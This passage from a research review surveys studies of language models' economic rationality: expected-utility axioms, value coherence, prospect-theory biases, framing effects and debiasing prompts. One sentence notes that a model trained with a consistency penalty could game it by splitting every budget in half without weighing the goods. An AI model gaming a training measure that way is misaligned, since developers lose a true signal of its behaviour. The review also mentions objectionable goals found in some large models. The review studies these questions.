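In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on four axioms that together imply expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models complied more when they could reason first, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, so using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

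That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in models that couldn't reason. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Buchanan and Foster asked models to compare two portfolios described by the same two measures, which is a very easy preference question, and averaging over both orders of the options removes one source of contradictions. Tak and colleagues used more varied questions, some of which left the goal open to interpretation.

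Reasoning also changed the models' choices, and perhaps their preferences. Tak and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on choices between a sure amount and a gamble. With reasoning on, it switched from one to the other almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure amount. Expected utility theory doesn't require this. The larger Qwen 3 models in the portfolio experiment, which answered without reasoning, were cautious. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but a risk attitude measured from a single-letter answer may not hold when the model calculates first.

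Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds and the same prize. Many people share this preference, which conflicts with standard expected utility theory. The model's neutral attitude to risk was easy to change. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Such prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly, so with a frightened persona its preferences were different but still fairly consistent.

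Reasoning does not remove contradictions between stated probabilities either. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that asked models to forecast logically related events and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length.

### Preferences about the state of the world

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues moved from money to values in general, giving models pairs of outcomes from a set of 510 and asking which they preferred. They found that a utility function fitted the answers well, and fitted those of larger, more capable models better. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

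Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy, and that real values should carry over to new cases. If a model prefers a new hospital to a new stadium, it should also prefer a better hospital to the same stadium. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three worse and three better variants of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. They had models choose between each rung and the same 30 outcomes from neighbouring categories, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given ladder and comparison outcome if it chooses each rung at least as often as the rungs below it.

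| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but larger models did not reliably do better. The middle model beat the largest in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it.

The pass rates make models look less consistent than they are, because one dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If a model had a 91 percent chance of getting each of the six steps right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 57 percent of the time. The test can also be too lenient. A model that always picks the first option would choose every rung exactly half the time and pass everything. Ajayi and colleagues recognise how strict the test is and also use gentler measures of the trend.

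Results from three sizes of one model family are weak evidence against a general effect of scale, particularly because developers often train small models to imitate large ones. The result is stronger evidence against the other half of the claim, because it shows that a utility function can fit a model's answers to a fixed list of outcomes well and still predict badly what the model will choose when one of those outcomes gets better.

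The format of the question may be part of the trouble. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that forcing a model to pick one of two options can distort the preferences researchers are trying to measure. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, write that the usual robustness checks change only incidental details such as syntax and the order of the options. A model that passes them might still show different preferences when the surrounding task changes.

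### Checking and training without an answer key

Most tests of a language model need someone to supply the right answers. Andrews argues that consistency tests don't, because of representation theorems from decision theory, such as Afriat's theorem about the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A researcher can therefore generate any number of budget problems and check the model's answers against one another. If the model passes, no other test of the same answers could show that it wasn't maximising some well-behaved utility function.

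Bruno de Finetti proved a similar theorem about beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that an agent is safe from such guaranteed losses exactly when its probabilities obey the rules of probability. Andrews notes that in 2025 Chadwick and colleagues built bets of this kind against real models, alongside their money pumps, and also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards to remove the weakness.

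A third theorem covers beliefs and preferences together. A model might state sensible probabilities and have consistent tastes but ignore those probabilities when it acts on its tastes. Andrews knows of no one who has run this joint test on a language model.

Each theorem comes with a measure of how badly an agent fails, such as 1 minus the CCEI, and Andrews suggests that developers could use these measures as penalties in training. He reports no experiment with this, though the fine-tuned Llama models show that training can at least reduce a bias towards one letter. Developers would need to guard against a model bringing the GARP penalty to zero by splitting every budget in half without weighing the goods.

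Andrews accepts that the penalties can't replace other training signals, because they don't depend on the model's goals. He points out that Mazeika and colleagues found objectionable goals in some of the same large models whose preferences they judged coherent. Identifying a consistent model's goals takes a further step. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out how heavily it must weigh each kind of mistake for that decision to make sense, though someone still has to judge whether those weights are right.

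## Testing models with questions that expose human biases

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions that people tend to answer inconsistently. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and the gamble in the second.

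In both questions, the safe option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal odds. Expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, judges options by their final sums, so an agent that follows it should choose the same way both times. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the final sum gets 38.7 from the safe option and an average of 38.2 from the gamble, so it should choose the safe option in both questions.

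Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was *prospect theory*. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and each further dollar matters less the further they are from that point. A standard version gives an outcome x the value

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

With σ = 0.5, the sure gain of $500 is worth 22.4 and the even chance of $1,000 is worth 15.8, so the person takes the sure gain. In the second question, the sure loss is worse than the gamble (−22.4λ against −15.8λ), so the person gambles.

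The parameter λ measures *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses, but it makes no difference in this pair because both options in the second question are losses. Someone with a λ of 2.25, a common estimate, would refuse a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. According to the theory, people also distort probabilities, which produces the fourfold pattern in Oprea's lotteries.

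### Sixteen questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models sixteen questions from this literature, including the pair above. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, with three each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and each model answered every question 100 times.

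The researchers called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the rules of probability, and human-like if it matched the irrational answer that most people give. They labeled all remaining answers "other". The table shows the percentage of the four largest models' answers to the preference questions that were rational and the percentage that were human-like.

| Bias tested (rational / human-like, %) | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
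|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity (the $1,000 and $2,000 pair) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss aversion | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Distorted probabilities | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Narrow framing (judging a gamble in isolation) | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (preferring known odds) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
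| Hyperbolic discounting (extra impatience about delays that start now) | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, a newer generation increased the share of human-like answers on preferences by 27 percentage points and the share of rational answers on beliefs by 41.

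Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes but don't test either in their experiments. Heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have given the newer models human-like preferences. More data and computing power may have helped the same models work out the correct probabilities.

A simpler possibility is that the models learned their answers to the sixteen questions from textbooks. The questions come from famous papers, and textbooks print the belief questions with the right answers and the preference questions with what most people chose. A model that had learned this material would answer the belief questions correctly and the preference questions as most people do. But this can't fully explain the models' behavior, because Bini and colleagues also had six of them forecast freshly generated random series.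 People tend to expect such series to be more persistent than they are. The smaller models made this mistake. The larger ones mostly avoided it when forecasting the next value, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead.

The trend on preferences is less certain. It rests on six questions, and most models gave the same answer to each one almost every time, so asking 100 times adds little evidence. Bini and colleagues also count GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although it came out later and scored higher on the general knowledge test they cite.

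Their definition of a rational answer is too narrow as well. In the $1,000 and $2,000 pair, only playing safe both times counts as rational. An agent that gambles both times is just as consistent, but they classify its answers as "other". An agent that cares only about the average payoff is indifferent, since every option averages $1,500, so it could play safe on one question and gamble on the other without breaking any axiom.

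### Gains, losses and reasoning models

The models in that study are now old, but wording also affects the answers of later conversational models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, all answering without reasoning first. Each scenario put 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option kept a third, and the gamble kept all or none. In the gain version of the disease scenario, the safe option meant that 200 people "are saved for certain", and in the loss version it meant that 400 "will die for certain".

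Before choosing, a model could also read some of seven information cards about the options, up to a set limit. The framing gap is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option when the scenario was worded in terms of gains than when it was worded in terms of losses.

| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss wording) | Gap without cards | Gap with up to 2 cards | Gap with up to 4 cards |
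|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, every model leaned the way people do, towards the safe option when the choice was worded as gains and towards the gamble when it was worded as losses. The cards usually narrowed the gap between the two wordings, but the models may not have become less sensitive to wording. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, which would push a model towards the safe option under either wording.

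Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, because an earlier study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. Ge and colleagues had 20 models and 360 Americans choose between the same three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the options were gains or losses, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw the probabilities or a list of past outcomes. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times.

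The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and order and explanations affected these models' choices much more. Neither group chose much like people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices.

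But this experiment is weaker evidence about framing than the citation suggests, because its gain and loss versions describe different choices. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. An agent that maximises its average payoff gambles on the gain and accepts the sure loss, and Ge and colleagues' score for frame consistency rewards this reversal. The score equally rewards taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, which is what prospect theory predicts people will do. A cautious agent that takes the sure amount both times gets the lowest possible score, though its choices are consistent with expected utility theory. This may explain why people seemed less affected by framing than conversational models were, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

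Better evidence comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026), which changed only the wording. Wang and Zhang had 82 models vote in an imaginary referendum in which everyone who picks A survives, and those who pick B die unless about half or more of the voters pick B. One wording starts from the individual ("If you choose option A, you will survive") and the other from the group ("If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive"). The models picked B 4.3 percent of the time under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second.

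A selfish voter should pick A, and one who worries about the people who pick B might pick B too, but neither has a reason to change their vote when the wording changes. The second wording never states that A is always safe, so a voter has to work that out. Models with visible reasoning seem to have done so more often, though the change in wording still affected them. Their share of B votes rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent, while the other models' share rose from 5.4 to 81.1 percent. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

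Ge and colleagues compared open models that differ mainly in their training, which helps show what separates conversational models from reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model in its ordinary version and like a reasoning model in its mathematical version. In the Olmo 3 family, later training stages, including one based on preferences between answers, had no systematic effect on choices. This counts somewhat against the conjecture that human feedback makes models choose like people, although the test was small, with only three pairs of gambles.

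### Imitation or bias

A model that gives the same answer as people may not have reached it the same way. It might weigh losses more heavily than gains, or it might only have read that people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tried to show in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy reported behaviour even when it is a bad guide.

Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas and so on. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so these choices are no evidence that people like Tenits more. Both models nevertheless favoured Tenits when choosing between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid in either currency. Swapping the names made the models favour Tanas.

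The models' inference is more reasonable than it looks, because the prompt also included the hint that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader given that hint would naturally take the examples as showing which currency people prefer. Copying those people also cost nothing when the fixed sum matched the lottery's value. In a companion experiment where people favoured one currency, the effect fell by more than half when copying them meant giving up half the money.

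Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested models for loss aversion by offering them coin tosses that won $6 or lost some other amount. They estimated λ from the size of the loss at which a model began to refuse. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, which they record as 1.35. Before the model chose, they showed it the abstract of one of three reviews of the human evidence.

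| Abstract shown | λ reported for people | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen 2.5's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The third review reported a λ of 1.31, and the models' results fell between these two rows. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But they had told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", and the information was a summary of how people behave, so a model that copied it was following instructions. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it left out that instruction. It described invented participants who were either loss averse or the reverse, and the models still followed the participants' behavior. It made almost no difference whether there were 43 participants or 10,583.

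So models readily copy behaviour described in the prompt. This doesn't show that they acquired their ordinary biases by copying their training data, and GPT-4o's baseline fits poorly with that explanation. With no abstract in the prompt, its λ was only 1.09, although its training data must have included many claims that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) also reports baselines below its human benchmark of 2.25, ranging from 1.12 to 1.90 across models.

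The human benchmark is in dispute too. Yechiam's reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data found no significant loss aversion when gains and losses were of similar size. If he is right, GPT-4o's 1.09 is close to the human figure. Estimates of λ can also depend heavily on the formula. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard version of prospect theory to data from their 360 people, they got a λ of 66. Another version, which drops λ and lets people choose more randomly among losses than among gains, fitted just as well.

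Models given personas do something closer to acting. When Yee and Koh told models to be investors who find losses particularly painful, λ rose as high as 3.00. The same persona also produced anchoring, a different bias in which estimates follow arbitrary starting numbers. The correlation between the starting numbers and the models' estimates reached 0.67. Prospect theory doesn't explain why fear of losses would cause anchoring, so the models may have been playing a generally irrational investor.

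Yee and Koh also wrote adversarial scenarios to distinguish reasoning from stereotype. In these, the stereotyped response is wrong, and a model can find the right one by attending to the details. A model must pass at least 70 percent of them before Yee and Koh call its biases even moderately valid as measurements. The test can detect a model that follows the stereotype blindly, but a model that passes could still have learned the bias from text.

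Some auctions are useful tests because the best bid doesn't depend on taste. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders should always bid what the item is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. People tend to bid too much, but *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that four models bid too little, by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average for items worth up to $49.

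The models made a different mistake from humans. Their most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is good advice for an ordinary auction, where winners pay their own bid. The models seem to have applied this familiar advice to the wrong problem. A risk-averse persona raised the average error from $3.20 to $4.71, although even a very cautious bidder does best by bidding the true value. A prompt using the endowment frame, another idea from prospect theory, seemed to make bids worse at first, but the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

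The case for real bias is strongest where models have few existing answers to copy. Chandramouli and Gernand found gaps of at least 23 points both in their original scenarios and in versions with the wording reversed, and most of these scenarios were about storms, wildfires and reserve funds, not the well-known disease problem. Bini and colleagues showed models price charts of 1,000 randomly chosen stocks and had them decide how much to invest in each, which the models could not have copied from a textbook. Larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, as people's do.

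Other results from the same experiments support the imitation explanation. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all their remaining framing gap came from the disease scenario worded as deaths, which closely resembles a famous question by Tversky and Kahneman. The explicit mention of deaths might also explain this, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation was correct.

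Each account probably explains some of the answers. A choice that changes with the wording is a problem for someone taking a model's advice, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to a researcher using the model as *Homo silicus* to predict what people will do in new situations.

### Prompts that reduce bias

Telling a model to be rational helps a little. When Bini and colleagues began their prompts by asking the model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the short request alone. This is consistent with Yechiam and Tarabeih's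 finding that describing a bias can induce it, though Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload.

Ge and colleagues found that most conversational models chose more rationally when asked to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that gain. The prompts asked for the choice before the explanation, so the mathematics may have come too late to help.

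Changing how the problem is presented seems to work better. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all its coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour affected its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Chandramouli and Gernand describe an October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the models' advice in about a third of high-stakes cases. Converting the probabilities to a standard form beforehand reduced the effect.

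In the auctions Zhu and colleagues ran, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the prompt explained that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay. It fell to $1.29 when the prompt spelled out what happens after a winning and a losing bid. Neither result quite reaches significance after correcting for all twenty prompts they tried. Asking models to consider the worst case had no clear effect on the bids, although it raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2 to 43 percent. The two prompts that reduced the error barely changed how the plans stated the payment rule, so anyone testing such a prompt should check the model's choices and not rely on its explanations.
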